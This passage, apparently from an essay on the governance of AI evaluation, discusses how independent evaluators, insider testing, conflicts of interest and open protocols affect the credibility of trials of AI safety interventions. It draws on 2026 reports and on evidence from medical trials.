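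*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for evaluators. The evaluator would record its questions, methods and required access before testing, and an oversight body would check that the requests are proportionate. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, so the company would not pass by default. Money would go through a common fund to separate funders from evaluators. Two authors work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, and would have an interest in a larger market for evaluation. The proposals are also untested in AI, although parts borrow from existing financial and internet regulation.

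Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. California has created an official designation for evaluators but does not require companies to use a designated evaluator. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, neither law calls for trials of safety interventions.

### The case for insiders and open protocols

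Insiders often run better tests because they know how to get the best from their models and can retrain them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. A voluntary European code calls for companies to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. OpenAI points out that the software around a model can change how well it uses tools or recovers from mistakes, so a tester unfamiliar with the model may get results that reflect a poor setup. This happened even to skilled researchers at Anthropic when they tested OpenAI's models.

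An evaluator's competence also affects credibility. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that an outsider's clumsy setup halves the trial's power to 40%. The outsider would miss 60% of the fixes that work, and a success they reported would warrant 67% confidence, compared with 80% for an insider who registers one outcome and keeps to it. The outsider's success would still be more believable than one from an insider who reports the best of five outcomes. The outsider's power would have to fall to about 18% before those two successes were equally believable.

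Evaluators who are independent of the developer can still have an interest in the result. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be tactful even if no contract demands it, and evaluators told NPR that their relationship with the companies was lopsided. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and company staff often move in the same circles and think about risk in the same way. Some outsiders may instead favour alarming results, because these attract attention. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, by both companies and outsiders, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and controls.

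Many researchers would therefore trust an open protocol more than any particular evaluator. The psychotherapy evidence gives this view some support, since allegiance seemed to matter less in better-run studies and in those where someone had checked how therapists delivered the treatment. In medicine, however, standard checks on trial quality did not explain the sponsorship effect in the Cochrane review. Among the most cited industry-sponsored trials, 90% of those with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one. Only 50 trials lacked a public protocol, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that publishing a protocol was enough to remove the bias.

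An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't check the trial themselves. If the trial uses an open model and the team publishes its code, training data and answers, a sceptic can replace the comparator, tune the competing intervention properly and rerun the test. That gives an evaluator with a stake in the result good reason to be careful, and readers can give more weight to the protocol. With a closed model, readers have to trust the developer's account of the tuning, the discarded attempts and often the model version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

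The chatbot developer uses an open model, so she can run most of the trial herself. She should ask the inventors of the rival fixes to tune their own arms under the same budget, and have someone with no stake in the outcome choose the comparator and write the hidden questions. She should also give that person the right to publish the results if she doesn't. This leaves most of the work to her, since she knows the model best, but removes the choices where her preference could most bias the results.
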